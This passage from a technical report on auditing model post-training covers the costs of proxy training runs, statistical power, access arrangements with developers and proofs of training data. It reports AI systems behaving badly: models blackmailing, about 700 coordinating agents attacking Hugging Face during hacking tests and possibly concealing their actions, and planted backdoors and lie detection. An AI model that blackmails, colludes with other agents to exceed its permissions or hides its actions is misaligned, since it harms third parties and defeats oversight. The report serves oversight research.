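6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10²¹ operations

A proxy with 3 billion parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹, or about 1/333 as much.

To convert operations into GPU-hours, the auditor needs to know how fast the chips run in practice. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100, a common data-centre GPU. By the 6ND rule, that is about 1.35 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. They report this speed as 41% of the chip's maximum.

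They priced an H100-hour at $2 in 2025. A more recent figure comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, who used $3.49 per GPU-hour, based on the prices of 41 cloud providers. At the newer price, the example costs:

| Training | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT run | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 4,440 | $15,500 |
| One proxy run | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 13 | $47 |
| 48 proxy runs | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 640 | $2,200 |
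| One full-size pair on a tenth of the tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 890 | $3,100 |
| 48 proxy runs and the pair | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1,530 | $5,300 |

The 48 proxies and the two full-size runs together cost about a third as much as the original run, and the full-size runs account for more than half of that. At the older price of $2, every cost would be 43% lower. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes a slower chip at $1.50 an hour with 40% utilisation, which works out at $3.40 per 10¹⁸ operations, or about $20,000 for the original run.

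Actual costs can be higher, because few runs use their chips as efficiently as Olmo 3's pretraining did. Beam's pretraining ran at 21% of the maximum speed of its newer GPUs. When Reflection trained the model on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, the figure fell to 7.7%, so each operation took nearly three times as long. An audit that trains on long agent transcripts could have the same problem. Crashes and restarts also raise costs. Only 77% of the time in Beam's pretraining went into training steps that Reflection kept.

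### The cost of evaluation

Developers report spending a large share of their compute on testing, especially with small models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives the H100-hours for a large set of preference-training experiments on Qwen3 models with Olmo 3's preference data:

| Model size | Training | Evaluation | Evaluation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 234 | 410 | 64% |
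| 1.7B | 315 | 356 | 53% |
| 4B | 1,787 | 723 | 29% |
| 8B | 1,578 | 500 | 24% |
| 14B | 2,809 | 614 | 18% |

Shrinking the model reduced the compute needed for training much more than the compute needed for evaluation. On these figures, an auditor would need about half as much compute for evaluation as for training with 3-billion-parameter proxies, and about a fifth as much with full-size runs. A single test with 500 short answers would take much less, but an audit also needs tests of general ability, several measures of misbehaviour and results from more than one checkpoint.

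Some jobs will fail. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) counted every job in a fine-tuning project that used roughly 1,100 H100-hours, about 500 of them for evaluation. Of the project's 554 jobs, 92 (17%) failed, were cancelled or were superseded.

### What a single full-size pair can confirm

The full-size pair costs more than the 48 proxies but gives much less precise results. With one seed per arm, the standard error of the difference is

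√(12.2 + 11.4) ≈ 4.9 points

If the pair showed a fall of 6 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a rise of 3.5 points to a fall of 15.5. If the true effect is a 6-point fall, the pair has only a 23% chance of producing a statistically significant result. That chance reaches 80% only for effects of about 14 points. A pair that showed no fall would be equally inconclusive, because its interval would still include a 6-point fall.

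The pair gives some evidence about direction. If the true effect is a fall of 6 points, the treatment will have the lower rate about 89% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no effect. The pair is therefore a reasonable check on a large effect that the proxies have already established, but it cannot confirm one as small as 6 points. The 89% figure also assumes that σ is the same as in the proxies, because we cannot estimate the noise in full-size training from a single pair.

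Confirming the 6-point effect at full size takes 6 seeds per arm, or 12 runs. If each run used a tenth of the tokens, the 12 runs would take 7.2 × 10²¹ operations in total, 20% more than the original SFT run, and cost about $18,600. An auditor who wrote down in advance that the rate would fall, and would treat a rise as a failed prediction, could use a one-sided test, which needs only 5 seeds per arm.

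### Why RL costs more

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute for RL into generation, policy updates and reward evaluation. With D generated tokens that the model also trains on, and a reward model with N_r active parameters that reads all of them, the total is roughly

2ND + 6ND + 2N_r D

Without a reward model, 10 billion tokens would take 8 × 10²¹ operations in the 100-billion-parameter model, only a third more than SFT on the same number of tokens.

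Counting operations greatly understates the GPU-hours needed for generation, because models generate text one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much compute for generation as for updates with their 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much with their 7-billion-parameter model. Reflection assigned between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generation for each GPU that updated Beam.

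Long tasks make an audit even harder to run. In Beam's training, the median attempt at a task took about 12 minutes, but in roughly one in five training steps, at least one attempt took more than six hours.

Suppose generation takes 5 times as many GPU-hours as updates for the full-size model and 14 times as many for the small proxy. The example then costs:

| RL training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
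| Full run on 10 billion tokens | 26,700 | $93,000 |
| One proxy run on 1 billion tokens | 200 | $700 |
| 48 proxy runs | 9,600 | $33,500 |
| One full-size pair on 1 billion tokens | 5,330 | $18,600 |

The proxies and the pair now use 56% as much compute as the full run, compared with about a third for SFT. The proxies account for most of the increase, since each uses 15 times as much compute as with SFT. This ratio is plausible for small models. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), SFT with low-rank adapters took an estimated 11 hours on one H100, while RL took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 15 to 29 times as many GPU-hours.

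A shorter run would be much cheaper. *What Broke & Why* reports about 28 hours on one H100 for 300 steps of RL on maths with a 4-billion-parameter model. 48 runs of that length would cost about $4,700, but the auditor would have to accept the risks of stopping early.

Running the reward model can take more compute than training the proxy. If the reward model is a judge with 100 billion active parameters and it reads a billion tokens of the proxy's output, it uses 2 × 10²⁰ operations, about eight times as many as the proxy's own generation and updates. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, nearly all the compute for training a 7.6-billion-parameter model went into running a fixed 32.5-billion-parameter model to estimate rewards. A smaller judge would save compute but might change the reward, which could be the part of post-training that the auditors suspect.

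Agent tasks also require computing for the environments they run in. Reflection used more than 20 computing clusters for the isolated environments in which Beam carried out its tasks. GPU-hours don't include this computing, and using a smaller model doesn't necessarily reduce it.

Wilhelm points out that under a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets fewer updates or fewer attempts. If an auditor gives proxies of two sizes the same compute, the proxies also differ in length of training, so the auditor cannot attribute a difference in their results to size alone.

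### What developers have spent on post-training

Published figures show that target runs can vary widely in how much compute they use. The GPU-hours in the table are for different chips, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Training | GPUs and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL on maths | 1 for about 28 hours | 28 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, released RL run | – | 763 |
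| Olmo 3 32B, SFT at one learning rate | 256 for 36 hours | 9,200 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, SFT | – | 17,200 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, additional RL | 224 for 21 days | 113,000 |
| Beam, RL | about 10,500 for about four weeks | 7.1 million |

The example's SFT run of 4,440 GPU-hours is small by these standards. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel, using about 37,000 GPU-hours in all. Their model was a third the size of the example's, so they must have trained it on much more data.

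RL compute varies the most. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a version released from step 40 of its RL run, which had taken less than a twentieth of the compute used for SFT. By contrast, Beam's RL took more than twice as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, which used 6,144 GPUs for about 22 days.

Many published figures omit part of the developer's spending. The Indic model's total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (comparison runs that leave out one ingredient), which make up most of an audit. Ettinger and colleagues reported elapsed time as well as dollars because the usual single figure, such as DeepSeek's $5.576 million for its V3 model, is less representative of what training takes.

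Developers already run experiments on the scale of the example audit. *Piccolo* (2026) describes 647 training attempts on a 27-billion-parameter model, which took about 6,300 accelerator-hours in total, or fewer than 10 per attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, four AI agents with 32 GPUs ran 500 jobs in 104 hours to post-train a 4-billion-parameter model, at a total cost of about $12,000 for the GPUs and agents. The proxy runs are a small expense for a frontier developer, but the expense of full-size confirmation needs justification.

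### Several experiments in one run

Testing several ingredients in the same run also saves compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) placed ten experiments in one pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They planted material including invented facts, leaked test answers and a backdoor, and measured a separate outcome for each experiment. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. An existing model with a matching recipe served as the control.

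Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five broadly reproduced the original findings. Together, the experiments hardly affected the rest of the model, whose accuracy on 10,000 unrelated questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the control.

This approach is valid only if the experiments do not interfere, meaning that each one's result has the same distribution whether or not the others are present. König and colleagues consider this assumption questionable when the experiments share a single run, because they all change the same parameters.

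Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a test that an auditor can run before combining several experiments in one training run. The auditor takes a checkpoint from partway through training and trains it for a few more steps, with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the training data. The auditor then measures the outcomes of all the experiments, returns to the checkpoint and does the same with the next experiment's data. A final run includes the data from all the experiments at once. If one experiment's data changes another's outcome, the two should not share a run.

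When this check was tried on benchmark answers, it showed clear interference, with training on the answers to ARC-Easy raising accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. It showed no significant interference among the paper's ten experiments, although it was unsuitable for one of them. Because the check uses only a few steps of extra training, it might also miss interactions that take longer to develop.

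Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours or when one changes a large part of the data. This rules out the simplest version of the method for the blackmail example, in which all five suspected parts of the post-training affect the same outcome. If one run left out all five and the blackmail rate fell, the auditor would not know which part caused the drop. Emergent misalignment is another obstacle, because training on narrow data can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. The method is better suited to a list of separate oddities, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, confusion about the date and a suspected backdoor.

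For suspects that share an outcome, the auditor can use a factorial design, in which each run leaves out a different combination of the five parts. Sixteen runs are enough to vary the five parts independently, with each part included in eight runs and left out of the other eight. Each comparison is still between two groups of eight runs, but the audit takes 16 runs instead of 48.

A factorial design can also find causes that removing one part at a time would miss. For example, if two datasets are each enough to produce the behaviour, it disappears only in the quarter of runs that lack both. However, the design estimates a part's average effect across many combinations, which can differ from the effect of removing that part alone from the full dataset. Confirmation runs should therefore remove only the most likely cause from the full dataset.

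### Measuring the effect of one training example

The smallest possible ingredient is a single example, and its effect may not last until the end of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured this by pretraining 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, one for each combination of eight seeds and four conditions. In three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a row that contained a 194-token passage. The passage was about a real person, about an invented person, or made of random characters. In the fourth condition, they left the batch unchanged. Until that step, the four models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical.

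Fifty steps later, the models had learned whichever of the two readable passages they had seen. Their prediction loss on that passage, measured in nats, was lower than that of models that had seen the other one, by 0.039 for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect.

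How much a result like this means depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a design has an 80% chance of detecting. In the notation used above, it is

minimum detectable effect = (z_α + z_β) × standard error

For the passage about the invented person, the smallest detectable effect at the end of training was 0.025 nats. The early effect of 0.039 nats would probably have shown up if it had lasted, so this is good evidence that it faded. For the passage about the real person, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the early effect, so that effect could have persisted in full without being detected. An auditor who reports finding no effect should always state the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

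*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) supports the finding that such effects fade, but does not show that they vanish. In OLMo 2, the effect of training on a document once fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Documents from early and late in training had left traces of similar size in the finished model, so the fading could not be detected from that model alone.

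Both studies are about pretraining. An example might have a more lasting effect in SFT, which has fewer steps and often repeats its data. Even so, the results are another reason to compare the treatment and control runs at several checkpoints, including one soon after the model trains on the suspect data.

Speck and Shepard also tested a common way to save runs, which is to give treatment and control the same seed so that some of the random variation might affect both equally and cancel out. This worked at the moment they inserted the passage, when the models were still identical. By the end, on the study's main measure of how far the models had diverged, the correlation between runs with the same seed was close to zero, and pairing them had saved almost no runs. Matching seeds takes no extra compute, but an auditor should not plan on fewer runs because of it.

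### Three budgets

The budgets below are original estimates for the example, and no published audit has tested them. They assume a σ of 3 points, 500 test prompts, a price of $3.49 per GPU-hour, and access to the developer's data and checkpoints. They include evaluation but not failed jobs, reward models, task environments or staff.

| Purpose | Runs | SFT | RL | Claim that the result can support |
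|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 18 proxies: 6 arms, 3 seeds | 360 GPU-hours, $1,300 | 3,700 GPU-hours, $13,000 | Removing this part changes the proxy's rate by a large amount, about 9 points or more. |
| Ranking causes | 48 proxies: 6 arms, 8 seeds | 960 GPU-hours, $3,400 | 9,900 GPU-hours, $35,000 | Removing this part changes the proxy's rate by about 6 points or more, or matters more than another part by at least that much. |
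| Confirming at full size | 12 full-size runs: 2 arms, 6 seeds, a tenth of the tokens | 6,400 GPU-hours, $22,000 | 33,000 GPU-hours, $115,000 | Removing this part changes the rate by about 6 points or more in a model of the target's size. |

Screening can identify suspects, but it would miss many effects smaller than 9 points, so it cannot rule any suspect out. It also doesn't correct for testing five suspects, so the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in five. The auditor should use new seeds to retest any effect the screening finds.

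With the second budget, the auditor can rank causes only when their effects differ enough. If removing one part lowers the rate by 8 points and removing another lowers it by 6, the auditor has found two causes but cannot say which matters more. The ranking also applies only to 3-billion-parameter models. To see whether the effects change with size, the auditor could repeat the 48 SFT runs with 10-billion-parameter proxies, which would cost about $7,400 for training alone.

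Even the third budget leaves training on the full dataset untested, because its runs use only a tenth of the data. Twelve SFT runs on all 10 billion tokens would cost about $220,000, including evaluation. The developer may already have one control, the original SFT run, but would still need the other eleven runs.

Confirmation takes more compute for larger target runs, because twelve runs on a tenth of the data use about 1.2 times the compute of the original stage. For RL on the scale of Beam's, that would be about 8.5 million GPU-hours, which few developers would use to answer one question about one behaviour. They could instead start the runs in both arms from a late checkpoint and train each run for 1% of the original's length, which would reduce the total to about 850,000 GPU-hours. This would show only the suspect ingredient's effect late in training.

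## What outside auditors need from the developer, and how they can check it

The budgets above are for an auditor who has the developer's data and checkpoints. An outside auditor has them only if the developer shares them, and developers guard much of this material closely.

### What a faithful rerun requires

An auditor can copy only the parts of the training recipe that the developer shares. The auditor can often substitute for a missing part, but can then use the run to answer only a narrower question.

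| Missing ingredient | Possible substitute | What the auditor can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, or a smaller one from the same family | An open model of similar ability | Whether the data can cause the behaviour in some model. The target's pretraining may have made it more or less susceptible. |
| The prompts | Public prompts, answered by the developer's model | Whether that model's responses carry the behaviour. The auditor will miss a cause that lies in particular prompts. |
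| The original responses or rollouts | New responses from the finished model | Whether imitating the finished model spreads the behaviour, but not how the finished model acquired it. |
| The reward model or grader | Saved rollouts with their recorded scores | Whether the reward favoured the behaviour, but not how the model would have turned out under a different reward. |
| The order of the stages and the training settings | Several plausible orders and learning rates | The direction of the effect, if every version agrees on it. |

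Conmy studied Gemma using substitutes for Google's own data. He could show that Gemma's responses passed on its tendency to blackmail, but not which part of Google's training had produced that tendency.

A developer that shares only the data that looks relevant can omit data that affects the behavior being audited, without anyone noticing. In Google DeepMind's experiments, 89 prompts about refusals raised the blackmail rate. A developer asked for "the data related to blackmail" would have left them out in good faith. The auditor therefore needs at least an inventory of the whole dataset, with the source and size of each part, and the right to draw random samples from all of it.

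### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about compute and training. A proxy audit needs the second kind, so it requires more from a developer than a test of the finished model does.

Privacy is another concern, because training data can contain personal information. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that even ordinary API access carries some risk, since outsiders can use a model's responses to train an imitation of it. Access to the original training data would make imitation even easier.

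Confidentiality also limits what auditors can publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. A proxy audit under similar terms might report the size of an effect without naming the dataset, so outsiders could not repeat the audit.

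### Who runs the training

When a developer runs the proxies and reports the results itself, as Anthropic did when it investigated blackmail by its Claude 4 models, it does not have to share confidential data. But readers have to trust that it used all the data, reported every arm and did not pick the most favorable checkpoint.

Honest developers also make mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic described three cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. Its first search had also missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them while gathering material for METR.

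The auditor can instead specify the runs and have the developer carry them out. The auditor chooses the arms, seeds and tests, and the data stays on the developer's computers. This prevents the developer from choosing a flattering comparison, but the auditor has to check that it ran what was asked. There are several ways to do this:

- The auditor can test the trained proxies directly instead of accepting a table of scores.
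- The auditor can pick a few runs at random and watch the developer repeat them. One SFT proxy in the earlier example costs about $47, so repeating five would add little to the bill.
- The auditor can plant a harmless marker in every arm, such as a few hundred examples in which a nonsense phrase calls for a particular reply. If a proxy does not react to the phrase, it probably did not train on the auditor's file. A reaction shows only that the marker examples were included, so this check cannot replace the others.

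Auditors have the most control when they run the training themselves in a secure environment, usually on the developer's premises. They can then follow up an unexpected result immediately with a new run. But they need time to learn the developer's training code, and they still depend on the developer for a complete set of data.

For most audits, the second arrangement with a few repeated runs is probably the best compromise. It exposes little confidential data and leaves the design to independent auditors. Running everything on site makes more sense when the developer has a strong interest in a particular result, for example after a serious incident.

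### What outside investigators have been allowed to do

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation.

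The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about the training of the main model involved. The researchers could not query that model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

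An OpenAI researcher did tell them that the company had sometimes trained its agents to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from the message board. Proxy runs could test this by training one model with the collaboration tasks and another without them, then comparing how often each joins an unauthorised project. The investigation used free API credits worth roughly $400,000, more than ten times the estimate for 48 RL proxies in the earlier example. A set of small proxy runs would have added modestly to the cost, but would have taken more than six days.

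The researchers' method of checking their data would work well in a training audit. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, then a broader set after they pointed out gaps, for a total of about 1,300. To check this dataset, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This worked because the message board was a separate record of the same events. An auditor could likewise draw random batches from a training log and look for their examples in the dataset the developer supplied.

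Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents. An auditor could usefully request a new training run to separate the effects of two changes that Anthropic made together in Claude Mythos 5, leaving out the environments about respecting boundaries and adding a penalty for needless questions.

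METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access.

A pilot programme at OpenAI comes closest to an outside audit of training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces work with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

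Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI will give Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and compute for its own tests. That is most of what a proxy audit needs, if Apollo can use the compute for training and has a say in which data counts as relevant. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

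The other assessments would also help an auditor of training. METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run using its checkpoints and rollouts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which is relevant to whether auditors can trust an audit's outcome measure.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI. For questions about causes, even the restricted version is clearly better than the older practice of testing only the final checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the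 final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. It says auditors should have access to staff, model internals, training processes, and records of compute use and governance, in proportion to the audit's scope and the level sought.

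The levels describe audits of a company's safety and security, so the last column below is an interpretation of where proxy runs would fit.

| Level | Access and reliance on the developer | Status in January 2026 | A matching proxy audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems. | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline | The auditor reviews proxy runs that the developer designed and carried out. |
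| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The auditor specifies the runs, inspects the training records and repeats some of the runs. |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes. | Not yet feasible | The auditor also verifies independently that the data and checkpoints are genuine and complete. |
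| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. | Not yet feasible | The developer proves that the disclosed data, and nothing else, produced the target's weights. |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could protect secrets during an audit by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that the developer cannot share. A proxy run needs the data itself, but a summary could help an auditor choose which datasets to test.

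### Whether more data can make up for less access

If a developer refuses one kind of access, an auditor might ask for more of something else. Goyal and colleagues measured how well such trades work in three auditing tasks. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in information about a model and predicts the answer to the audit question. They then varied three resources:

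- **Access** starts with the model's output alone, then adds its probabilities or raw scores, then its hidden layers one by one.
- **Data** is the number of queries and responses that the auditor has.
- **Compute** is the number of parameters in the probe, from 500 to 200,000.

Their "compute" is therefore the size of the auditor's probe. It doesn't include retraining the audited model to find a cause, so their figures don't show how much compute proxy runs need.

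| Task | Models audited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More data or a larger probe reduced the average error by up to 0.10, and more access by at most 0.03. |
| Detect whether a developer has passed off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | With the output alone, the probe did no better than chance, however much data it had. More access helped most. |
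| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Seeing one hidden layer helped most. Further layers added little. |

The clearest comparison comes from the lie-detection task, where having one hidden layer helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

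The rate differed between models. For Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers, but in the manipulation task no amount of data could replace access beyond the output. A regulator who based one access rule on a single model or task could easily require too much access or too little.

More access did not solve the generalisation problem either. With all the data and layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Extra data sometimes lowered the scores on other kinds, perhaps because the probes had overfitted to the first.

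Researchers could measure how well data, checkpoints and training runs substitute for one another in proxy audits. They would plant a known cause in a model's post-training, give teams different combinations of the three, and count how often each team found the cause. Goyal and colleagues cite a similar earlier exercise, in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team with only API access did not.

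### Proving which data produced a model

Even an auditor who runs every proxy on site has to trust that the developer's files are the data that trained the target. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check this, which they called proof of training data. In outline, it works as follows:

1. During training, the developer records the data in order, the code, the settings and the random seeds, and saves checkpoints at intervals.
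2. The developer gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the record. This short fingerprint changes if anyone alters the record, so the developer cannot quietly rewrite it later.
3. The auditor picks some intervals at random, retrains from the checkpoint at the start of each and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.
4. The auditor also tests how well each checkpoint predicts the data listed just before it. Models briefly remember what they have just seen, so data that the developer listed but never used stands out.

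Suppose the record of the example's SFT run has 100 equal intervals, and the developer has falsified 10 of them. An auditor who retrains five random intervals would include at least one falsified interval 42% of the time. Retraining 25 would raise that to 95%, using a quarter of the original run's compute. If the developer had falsified one interval, retraining 25 would include it only 25% of the time.

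Small additions to the training data are the hardest to catch. Different chips round numbers differently, so the retrained model rarely matches the saved one exactly and the auditor has to allow some tolerance. A developer could add a few examples whose effect on the model falls within that tolerance. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

Later work has tried to remove the need for tolerance. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh made training runs match exactly on different types of GPU by calculating at higher precision and recording how borderline numbers were rounded. Two parties can then compare hashes to find the first step at which their runs differ. The demonstrations used small models, including a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

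Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. This would answer the objection about trade secrets, but producing the proofs is very slow. In a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

For RL, the developer would have to save the rollouts and their rewards as well as the prompts. The auditor could retrain on saved rollouts as in SFT, then rerun the reward model on a random sample to see whether it gives the recorded scores.

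The auditor should check that the hash of the last checkpoint matches that of the released model. If it doesn't, the developer may have trained the model further. The developer's compute records should also fit the training it has disclosed. If a stage used twice the GPU-hours that its tokens and model size imply, the auditor should ask what the rest was for. The gap could come from crashes, inefficient hardware or an undisclosed run.

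### A checklist for a reported proxy audit

| Question | What a convincing report contains |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | The suspect ingredient, the behaviour, the target model, and what replaced the ingredient in the control |
| Did the team commit to its predictions? | A dated copy, held by someone outside the team, with the result that would have refuted the claim |
| Is the comparison fair? | Matching prompts and amounts of training, and a control for removing or replacing random examples |
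| Could the proxy show the behaviour? | A test with data already known to cause something similar |
| Does the proxy follow the target's recipe? | The same stage order and number of passes, a learning rate set by the developer's scaling rule, and a list of every departure |
| How precise is the result? | The number of seeds in each arm, the confidence interval and the smallest effect the audit could have detected |
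| Does it hold at other sizes? | Proxies of at least two sizes, and full-size check runs for any claim about the size of the effect |
| Who did what? | The names of those who chose the arms, ran the training and scored the results, with any payments or financial ties |
| Is the data genuine and complete? | An inventory of the full dataset, and a check against a separate record such as training logs |
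| Did the team report every run? | A count of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones |
| What did the developer remove? | A statement of its redaction and veto rights, and which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see |
| Does the conclusion match the evidence? | A clear distinction between data that can cause a behaviour and data that did cause it in the target |
| When does the finding lapse? | The model version and training recipe it covers, and the changes that would call for a new audit |
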